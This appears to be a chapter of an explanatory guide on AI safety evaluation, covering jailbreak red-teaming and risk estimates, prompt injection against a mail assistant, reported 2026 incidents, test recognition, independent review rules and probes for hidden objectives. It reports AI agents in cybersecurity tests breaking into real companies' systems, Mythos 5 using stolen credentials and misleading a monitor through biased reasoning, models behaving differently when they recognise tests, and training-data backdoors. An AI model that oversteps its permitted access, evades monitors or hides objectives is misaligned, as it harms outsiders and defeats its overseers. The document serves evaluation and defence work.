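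An unclaimed bounty is easy to overrate as evidence of security. It may mean that the people who looked could not find a jailbreak, but it may also mean that few people looked or that someone found one and could sell it for more. The developer in the example safety case therefore also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

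A developer still has to decide whether seven hours, or seventy, is enough. The example safety case, published in May 2025, answers this by comparing the work that safeguards add with the work attackers are willing to do. It considers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. (FAR.AI's floor of $14,000 would be within such a person's means.)

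Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Red-team members then try to get the answers out of the protected assistant, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). For each member, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer lets members carry on and adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which a separate team measures.

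The curve shows how much slower an attacker's project becomes. If a novice needs some number of answers to reach a given chance of success, the time needed with safeguards is the time needed without them plus the time spent evading them for those answers. The yearly risk is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant on the market and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which has to stay below a threshold set in advance.

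The numbers in this example are invented. Red-team members fulfil 10 requests in 80 hours, 20 in 160 and 40 in 320. A full-time attacker works 160 hours a month and can use 40 answers a month. Getting 40 answers past the safeguards takes 320 hours, which adds two months of evasion to each month of progress. A one-month project therefore takes three months, and a four-month project takes twelve.

| How long attackers keep trying | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
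|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.65** | **4.3** | **0.85** |

The 14% is the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would give after four months. If each success does $10 million of damage, the unprotected assistant adds $36.5 million a year and the protected one adds $2 million. If the threshold is $5 million, the developer may release the assistant with its safeguards on. Most of the benefit of the safeguards comes from people who give up before they make any progress. The few who persist for a year account for all the remaining added risk.

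The straight-line curve is the most fragile part of the example. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours, as the AI Security Institute's expert did, can then get answers to all 40 requests with little further effort. The safeguards would then delay a month of progress by only a day. To prevent this, the example safety case has the developer retrain the safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. If each update forced the attacker to start a new seven-hour search, and he needed two answers on each of 20 working days, he would spend 140 hours a month on evasion. That is less than half the delay in the invented example, and it disappears if the updates don't block his jailbreak.

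### What the estimate assumes

According to the safety case, some of its model's assumptions are false, but a developer can choose numbers that make the errors overstate the risk. The main assumptions are listed below.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Red-team members are at least as able as the expected attackers, with equal resources and strong incentives | The testers get bored, or an expert joins the attackers |
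| The test requests represent what attackers need | An attacker needs only one missing step, and it isn't in the set |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | The company relaxes a filter after complaints from customers |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | The model detects the test |
| An attempt takes at least two weeks, and the number of attempts per year is fixed | A widely reported success attracts imitators |
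| The assistant affects the risk only through the time attackers need | It also suggests a plan they would never have considered |

The argument depends most on the first assumption. If attackers are twice as fast as the red team at evading safeguards, the curve overstates the delay by a factor of two, and no later step corrects the error. Under the safety case, the developer therefore hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and replaces those who do much worse than their colleagues. The contractors may not own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a release. They get at least as much information about the safeguards as an attacker would have, and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them.

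These are sensible conditions, and an outsider could check most of them from contracts and pay records. But the safety case requires only that the average red-team member be more competent than the average novice. That is enough if every attacker works alone, but novices can also copy methods published by the best attacker in the world.

### When someone publishes a jailbreak

Once a jailbreak is published, the next attacker may be able to copy it in a minute instead of working for weeks to find one. The time the red team spent then overstates the effort an attack takes, and people who would have given up after a month can easily get past the safeguards.

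In the safety case, the developer keeps testing after release and commits to a response time. The red team has months to continue searching for jailbreaks and has access to whatever attackers are sharing. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a jailbreak bounty as another source of warning. If the estimate shows that risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant.

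A month can be enough because novices still need time to complete a project with the answers they get through a jailbreak. The paper simulates a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. That figure depends on the example's parameters, so a developer would have to run the simulation with its own.

Under a harsher assumption, the risk in the invented example above jumps to the unprotected level as soon as the jailbreak appears and returns to normal after a month. That month adds about $3 million and the other eleven add $1.8 million, for a total just under the $5 million threshold. A second such month in the same year would raise the total to $7.8 million, so the developer needs to estimate how often jailbreaks will appear as well as how fast it can respond. This calculation leaves out what attackers learned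 during the month, which they keep after the repair.

The reply is convincing when the project is slow and the developer finds out quickly. It is weaker if criminals share a jailbreak privately, because the month starts only when the developer notices. It fails for open-weight models such as Beam, since a developer can't repair or withdraw copies that other people run. The safety case also excludes harms that take only a few requests or a few days, and leaves them as an open problem.

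Prompt injection against the mail assistant is one of those quick harms, because a stranger who copies a published message can obtain a bank statement within minutes. The maker could still use red-team hours to compare versions of the assistant, but it would have to respond to attacks within minutes or hours rather than a month. The simplest way to do that is with a switch that turns off the sending tool for every customer. The maker should test this switch before release.

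## Reports of tests whose assumptions failed

Testing a switch that turns off the mail assistant's sending tool is safe only if the test mailbox can't reach real people. In 2026, several AI companies learned that a similar assumption about their cybersecurity tests was false. One of the failures went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Models told that they had no internet access

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's machines and retrieve secret information. Irregular, a testing firm, built them for several developers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online. Some models failed to reach the intended target, looked elsewhere and broke into real companies'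 systems. In one exercise, the invented company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that website in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular's test environments, by contrast, were not isolated. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. It was able to reach two of the three affected companies, and neither had noticed anything.

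In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a stranger's machine, an incident the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

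Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also exploited a real website, and Meta confirmed a similar case in August, as CTV News reported. Google's case dates from May. In Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google says that Gemini got into three websites that it mistook for part of the test. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google did not make the case public until September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it discovered its mistake.

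Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the failures were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and the logs of any hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity. But in a test that is supposed to be offline, any outside traffic is a fault, so a network alarm could have caught the problem without anyone interpreting the model's actions.

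The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a different problem, which a general security alarm caught much sooner. In a test that deliberately gave agents internet access, the agents began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July. The alarm detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

The open connection was only one of the false preconditions in these cases.

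| Precondition | How it failed | Check before the test |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is offline | Irregular's environment had an open internet connection | Try to reach an outside address from inside |
| The invented target's name belongs to nobody | It matched a real domain | Look up the name before every run, since people keep registering new domains |
| The task has a permitted solution | Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable; faulty prompts led some of UK AISI's agents to believe that no permitted solution existed | Confirm that the intended route works |
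| The model can give up | Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but the harness did not let it | Try the abort command |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be online.

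### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

These reports show that a test environment can fail for months without anyone noticing, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 include every run that Anthropic initially thought could have gone online, and most of those may never have faced an unreachable target or a misleading name. In UK AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five for that model.

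The public count of cases is also incomplete. The Record notes that Irregular's account omitted the total number of incidents. A developer that never searched its old runs for incidents would have none to report, even if some had occurred.

A single case may not show how a model usually behaves. One of Anthropic's internal research models broke into a company's system but stopped once it realised that the target was real. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. Anthropic later reran the model from the point where it had stopped, and the model backed away only about 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck.

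Reruns of this kind give a rate only for runs that have already reached the chosen point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) that Mythos 5 launched the most serious attack from the UK AISI test in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that started from the beginning. In that exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use, so the figures are better suited to comparing models than to predicting harm.

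### A record for every run

Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, the one with the matching name. But Anthropic's four incidents came from four different exercises, and SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Irregular built all four. If the fault was in one scenario, an Irregular customer has to recheck one score, but if it was in a network that many exercises shared, every score from that network is in doubt.

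A commentary in SC Media proposes that the testing firm keep a dated record of each run, so that it can identify months later which runs used a faulty configuration. The record overlaps with the list of what is needed to repeat a test, but it shows what was actually in force during each run. The table adapts the proposed fields to the mail assistant.

| Field | Example for one run |
|---|---|
| Run number and date | Run 207, 12 March |
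| Environment and harness version | Test mailbox 3, harness 1.4 |
| Network access in force | Model provider only; an outside address was unreachable at 09:10 |
| Targets | The test mailbox and two invented addresses, both confirmed as unowned that morning |
| Model and safeguards | Dated model version; filter 2.1 on |
| Shared or separate infrastructure | Mail server shared with two other customers |
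| Evidence kept | Reference number of the full recording |

The entry on network access should come from a measurement, because the test environment may not be isolated even if the contract guarantees it. The entry on shared infrastructure matters when the testing firm finds a fault during another customer's test.

Reconstructing this information later is often impossible, because the firm may have deleted its logs or changed a setting without recording which runs used it. Even Anthropic, which still had its transcripts, missed some of the relevant runs the first time.

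### Correcting a published result

Suppose the maker has published its result of no successful injections in 520 attempts, with an upper bound of 0.57%. Two months later, the testing firm discovers that harness 1.4 deleted the planted text before the assistant could read it. According to the commentary in SC Media, a notice of such a fault should identify the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed and any contact with outside networks. The notice should also list the evidence the firm has examined and the evidence that is missing.

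According to the run records, 180 of the 520 attempts used harness 1.4. The maker should withdraw those 180 and recalculate from the other 340, which raises the upper bound to 0.88%. It should also revisit any decision based on the old figure. With Kaur's higher pair of failure rates and even prior odds, 520 clean attempts justified a release if a leak was no more than about 14 times as bad as a delay. With 340, that limit falls to between five and six times.

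If the testing firm can't identify which runs used harness 1.4, the maker should suspend the whole result until someone repeats the test. Whether or not the firm can identify them, the maker should leave the old figure visible, with the date and reason for the change, because some buyers will already have relied on it.

A fault that helped the attacker casts doubt only on the successful attacks. If harness 1.4 had left the filter off, the 180 failed attacks would still count, since the attacker would have had an easier task than in real use. A successful attack would need repeating with the filter on before the maker could count it against the product.

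An open internet connection could raise or lower the score of a hacking exercise, because the model might find help online or spend hours attacking the wrong company. No calculation can correct for that, so the tester has to run the exercise again. Anthropic's July report describes the harm to outsiders but gives no corrected scores.

### Models that recognise a test

Even in a sound test environment, a clean result is informative only if the model behaves as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it is being watched. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' ability to recognise tests, notes that such a model may also behave worse because it expects its actions to have no consequences.

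*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures recognition of tests by counting how often a model mentions being tested without being asked, and by asking it to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's results for two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who only counted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

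A model's mentions of being tested are still useful for finding unrealistic tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs that models recognised a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests than in real traffic. In tests that simulated real use, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in the jailbreak test. Beam's jailbreak results are therefore more suspect than its other safety results, though the report warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

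Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff studied open-weight models, in part by inserting thoughts about being tested into their reasoning, and found that such thoughts had little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that these thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that they made models take fewer covert actions. In another study, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test.

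The results may differ partly because recognition takes several forms. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which form the researchers measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that behaviour also depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is taking, and that models are more likely to comply when they think the test is about their capabilities. A single rate of recognition can hide such opposing effects.

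The mail assistant's result would be weaker evidence if the assistant recognised some of the attempts as tests. Suppose it recognised 45.5% of the 520 attempts, the rate for Opus 4.6, and always behaved well in those. Only about 283 attempts would then be evidence about real use, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.05%. This rough calculation assumes that recognition is unrelated to which messages would have worked. If the assistant recognised exactly the messages that would otherwise have fooled it, the clean result would be no evidence about real use.

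Recognising a test undermines the result less if the assistant would be just as suspicious in real use. UK AISI's case study makes this point about tasks that look like tests wherever they occur. For example, the assistant might mistake a thief's clumsy email for a test even in a real inbox, and would then ignore it there too. Invented customers and implausible bank statements are a bigger problem because real inboxes don't contain them. The maker could ask the assistant to distinguish recordings of test runs from recordings of real use, shared with the customers' consent, and rewrite the test messages until it does little better than chance.

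A model's statements about its surroundings are also weak evidence of what it has recognised. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after concluding that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, the model judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, it had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. One of Anthropic's monitors also accepted the model's account, flagging about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

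A developer might therefore be wrong to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model knew it was in a test. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it said that some or all of its surroundings were fake. It had said the same while using stolen credentials to get into a real security company's database.

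## Independent review and what should trigger it

Anthropic found one of its four incidents only because it was collecting transcripts for an outside review. The mail assistant's maker could arrange such a review too, but "independently reviewed" can mean that outsiders attacked the product themselves, checked the maker's own tests, or judged whether the evidence supports the claim.

### Three jobs for an outsider

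The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how its members use outside assessors. Some assessors choose their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, so they can find failures the developer never thought to look for.

Independent reviewers can check the developer's tests by rerunning them or studying their design. To rerun a test, they need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum admits that this is often difficult. Studying the design requires less access but can't reveal a bug in the running software. For example, a reviewer who read the developer's plan would notice that the 520 messages came from 20 templates, but would have to run the test or open the recordings to notice that the harness had deleted the planted text.

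An outsider can also judge the whole argument, from the evidence to the decision to release. According to the Forum, these reviewers look for errors such as treating a lack of evidence for something as evidence that it doesn't exist. They work mainly from documents, which describe how the designers intended the system to work.

| Job | What the outsider needs | What it settles for the mail assistant | What it can miss |
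|---|---|---|---|
| Run new tests | A working copy, a test mailbox, a description of the filter, and time | Whether attackers the maker didn't direct can get the assistant to send mail | Attacks these testers don't think of |
| Check the maker's tests | The same model version, the 520 messages, the harness, the judge's rule and the recordings | Whether the zero is real | Attacks the maker never included |
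| Judge the claim | The threat model, results, assumptions and pass mark | Whether the results justify selling the assistant | Faults that the documents don't mention |

If an outside firm reran the 520 messages and also got zero, the maker could truthfully advertise an independent review. But the firm would have confirmed only the count, and the assistant might still fail on the first message from a twenty-first template.

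Some reviews combine the jobs. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its laboratories. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will test models and judge four claims, including one that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

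### Events that should bring the reviewer back

The first version of the maker's test record listed four review triggers. The maker finds more by sorting triggers by cause. For comparison, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign it to update their report on a model if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that their justification for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

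The table gives a wording for each of the maker's triggers and the nearest ground in the EU code.

| What sets it off | Wording for the mail assistant | Nearest ground in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | Before customers get a new model version, tool, channel or source of permitted addresses | "access to additional tools"; a material change in how products use the model |
| A result over the limit | In any test, one email leaves for an address the user did not choose | A condition that the developer listed in advance has come true |
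| A new attack or stronger attacker | Someone publishes an attack that works on a rival assistant, or a new attacking model breaks ten more of our 100 reference scenarios than the last one did | Developments that "materially undermine the external validity" of the tests |
| A fault in the test | A planted message failed to reach the assistant in a run we counted, or the positive control resists attacks that used to work | Reasons to think the assessment is "materially inaccurate" |
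| A real incident | A stranger's message makes one customer's assistant send mail, or the checking program blocks twice as many forbidden emails as in the week before | "serious incidents and/or near misses involving the model or a similar model" |
| A rise in what the system can do | The assistant completes ten percentage points more of a fixed set of multi-step tasks than it did when tested | A material change in capabilities, including from an "increase in inference compute" |
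| A date | Six months after the last review, even if nothing else has happened | "at least every six months" for the developer's most capable models |

The numbers in the middle column are matters of judgement, but a customer can check whether the developer kept to them. The EU code's grounds depend on the word "materially", and the developer decides what is material. The code partly makes up for this by having developers describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification "would no longer hold". A developer who does this carefully has to write triggers much like those in the table.

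The maker knows about its own changes and dates in advance, so it can finish the review before they occur. The other triggers work only if someone notices the event. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests would have counted as a test fault under any sensible definition, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. The maker needs an alarm or a named person to detect each of these triggers. The fixed date limits the damage if they fail.

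Near misses should also trigger a review because they are more common than harm. If the model follows a thief's instructions but the checking program blocks the email, the customer loses nothing. But a sudden rise in blocked emails suggests that someone has found wording that works on the model, and the maker can learn this before the thief gets past the checking program.

Different triggers call for different amounts of work. A published attack may need a day of testing, while a new model version may need fresh attackers for several weeks. If every trigger led to a full review, the maker would have a strong incentive to interpret the wording of the triggers narrowly.

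### European rules

The EU code requires developers to have the model tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as by their own staff. Where appropriate, the evaluators get access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A stranger would need much less time to attack the mail assistant, but the code deals with risks such as help with biological weapons, where testers have to find out what the model could do without its safeguards.

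A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when it searches early for qualified testers, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, which requires equal or lower scores on capability benchmarks and no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The word "known" is a weakness for security, because a developer that hasn't attacked the new model may not know that its safeguards are easier to break.

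The code links its grounds for an update to outside testing only indirectly. When one of these grounds arises, the developer does a new risk assessment, which includes outside tests unless an exemption applies, but it may reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. If the developer has deliberately changed the model, it must finish the assessment before it sells the changed version.

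The experts who led the drafting expected these rules to apply to five to 15 companies. The mail assistant's maker would probably not be one of them, but the company that supplies its model might be. The maker could ask that supplier when it last updated its report and why.

The AI Act separately requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, undergoes a substantial modification. The assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a substantial modification does not necessarily lead to independent review.

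Summarising email is not normally a high-risk use. If the maker began selling the assistant to employers to rank applicants by their emails, its purpose would change and the stricter rules would probably apply. A better attack would not count as a substantial modification, however much it weakened the product, because the definition covers only changes to the system.

### American commitments and OpenAI's reviews

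Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and an internal team to check them, appoint an outside auditor, and form an independent board committee.

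Under the accord, an auditor checks the developer's work by assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company set an alarm to go off only after a thousand suspicious actions, an auditor could confirm that it operated as intended without asking whether the threshold was sensible. The accord also sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing methodology, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

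The companies later added deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The published terms do not specify any event, such as a new model or a break-in, that would require the auditor to conduct another review.

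OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, uses a different trigger. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The model may be the same after the move, but it can have access to more. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The mail assistant's maker could likewise review the evidence before the assistant moves from a test mailbox to employees' mail, and again before it reaches customers.

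Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet the company's criteria. This is some evidence that the criteria affect OpenAI's decisions. One delay can't show how strict the reviews are, but reviews that never delayed anything would be less credible.

OpenAI has also proposed starting reviews earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", while describing full safety cases as an aspiration. On 30 November the company also proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each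 threshold, and the first would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. No other developer has to follow the proposal, but it would place the review before the more capable model exists.

### Minor and major changes

Reviewing every edit is impractical, so someone has to decide which changes need review. Common Criteria, the scheme that scores attacks on certified products, has long had rules for this. When a developer changes a certified product, it analyses how each change affects security and sends the analysis to the body that issued the certificate. If that body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends its approval to the new version without a new laboratory evaluation. A major change requires a new evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results for unchanged parts.

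The scheme also allows a laboratory to reassess an unchanged product when attacks have improved. Makers of language-model products need such reassessment even more than smart card makers do.

The most useful part of the Common Criteria rules is that the developer proposes the category but an outsider decides it. Under the EU code, the developer makes the equivalent decision and informs the regulator.

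The distinction is harder to apply to language models because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. An engineer can show that a new button colour on a firewall's control panel doesn't change the code that blocks traffic, but there is no equivalent way to show that one new sentence in the mail assistant's system prompt leaves its resistance to injection unchanged. Passing every test in the regression suite wouldn't prove it either.

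The maker can classify changes more reliably by classifying them separately for each claim. Ordinary code enforces the rule on outgoing mail, so for that rule a new model version is a minor change, while a change to the list of permitted addresses is a major one. For the claim that strangers can't make the assistant write misleading summaries, the categories are reversed.

### Claims that something hidden is absent

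For some claims, outside reviewers may need a different kind of evidence, no matter how often they repeat their review. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in their position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that tests of behaviour can't establish that a model has no hidden objective.

One survey covered 17 laws, codes and guidelines on AI governance from 13 jurisdictions, plus four other texts for comparison. For each text, it compared the access assumed by the evidence the text accepts with the access outside evaluators usually get. Most were rated amber, meaning that outsiders could check the claims only in part. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, was the only one rated partly green, because it mostly limits itself to claims that testers can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs. California's SB-53, a law on transparency for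 advanced AI, was rated red.

The survey is the weaker part of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts. SB-53 was one of the four, but they wrongly say it dropped civil penalties. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. They also give SB-53 and the AI Act's article on the most advanced models the same access code but different colours. They rate SB-53 red by reading into it a claim that hidden objectives are absent, although the law mainly requires developers to disclose how they assess and manage risk. They acknowledge that regulators may have chosen to require good process instead of proof of the outcome.

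The main argument doesn't depend on the survey. Seth and Sankarapu separate bounded claims, which testers can break down and measure, from claims that some hidden property is absent. They accept behavioural tests as evidence for bounded claims but not for claims of absence, because a model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same record as a model without one.

The difference applies even to the mail assistant. "Two specialists failed in 40 hours" is a bounded claim. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the model forwards bank statements whenever an email contains a certain odd phrase. None of the 520 messages contains the phrase, so the tampered model is as likely to pass as a clean one, which in Kaur's terms is a likelihood ratio of 1.

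However, a model may not hide its objective so well. If a model revealed its hidden objective in 1% of runs, it would get through 300 independent runs without a slip only about 5% of the time. Clean results from behavioural tests can therefore be evidence against a hidden objective, but only to the extent that the tester can justify assuming a minimum rate of slips. This is difficult because newer models are often better at recognising tests. Behavioural tests are much better at showing that a hidden objective exists, since one clear slip can be enough.

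Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without proving that every failure is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and that engineers understand the failures comparatively well. Their reply is reasonable, but it supports making modest claims about AI and doesn't show that evidence from inside the model would be any better.

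### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers supply three kinds of internal evidence along with ordinary test results. The first comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, for example to recognise when a request concerns biological weapons. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes, which helps them find the components behind a refusal. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training, which shows whether those components appeared during the training.

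An outside verifier would repeat all three analyses in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the model's weights sealed. The verifier or another independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the developer could agree to raise them but not lower them. For the probe, the minimum is an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it scores a random positive example above a random negative one 95% of the time. The verifier would work within a fixed computing budget and publish the outcome even if the analyses failed.

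The proposal doesn't quite fit the problem that motivates it. Claims in the pilot must take the form "the model reliably does X in context C", and the verifier must be able to determine whether the model does X on examples held back from the developer. The paper's example is refusing detailed help with biological weapons, a bounded claim that behavioural tests can already support. The pilot would exclude a bare claim that the model has no hidden objective.

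Probes also make mistakes. In the best results Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If ten in every 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch nine or ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The probe would help a team choose which responses to read, but it wouldn't show that there was no deception, especially if the model deceived in a way the probe's training examples didn't cover.

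Other evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. In one experiment, teams with interpretability tools did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. Either the tools or the data may have made the difference. Models' internal activity is also hard to read because a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small-scale patching feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on models above 405 billion is still out of reach in an enclave.

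They recognise that their remedy could give a weak claim "a veneer of causal explanation", and that developers might train models to produce tidy probe results. They hope that agreement among three methods would be harder to fake than a result from one. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims. That would be sensible even if the pilot succeeds.

Another way to deal with a hidden objective is to limit what it could do. The mail assistant's checking program would stop an email to a thief whether the model was obeying the thief's message or a phrase planted in its training data, so the maker wouldn't have to prove that no such phrase exists. A third way is to examine how the developer trained the model. Apollo's first claim at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. To test it, its researchers will have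 training data and records of interventions during training, which outsiders rarely see. These may reveal a bad incentive even if neither the model's answers nor a probe does.

### When the developer chooses the reviewer

A developer who selects and pays the reviewer can pick a lenient one, keep awkward questions out of the contract, or hire someone else after a bad report. Most proposed remedies limit what the developer can do once the review has started.

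Under the EU code, evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings, and the developer must explain its choice of evaluator. For access after release, the developer must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not misusing customers' data. Its disclosure procedure can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publishing them would increase the risk.

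OpenAI's arrangements have similar aims. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Apollo has published its own terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

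The terms on interviews are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would know that something is missing but not what it is.

Critics think the assessors' access is too narrow. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors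 can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Slack access matters more for finding out which tests worried the staff than for rerunning a test.

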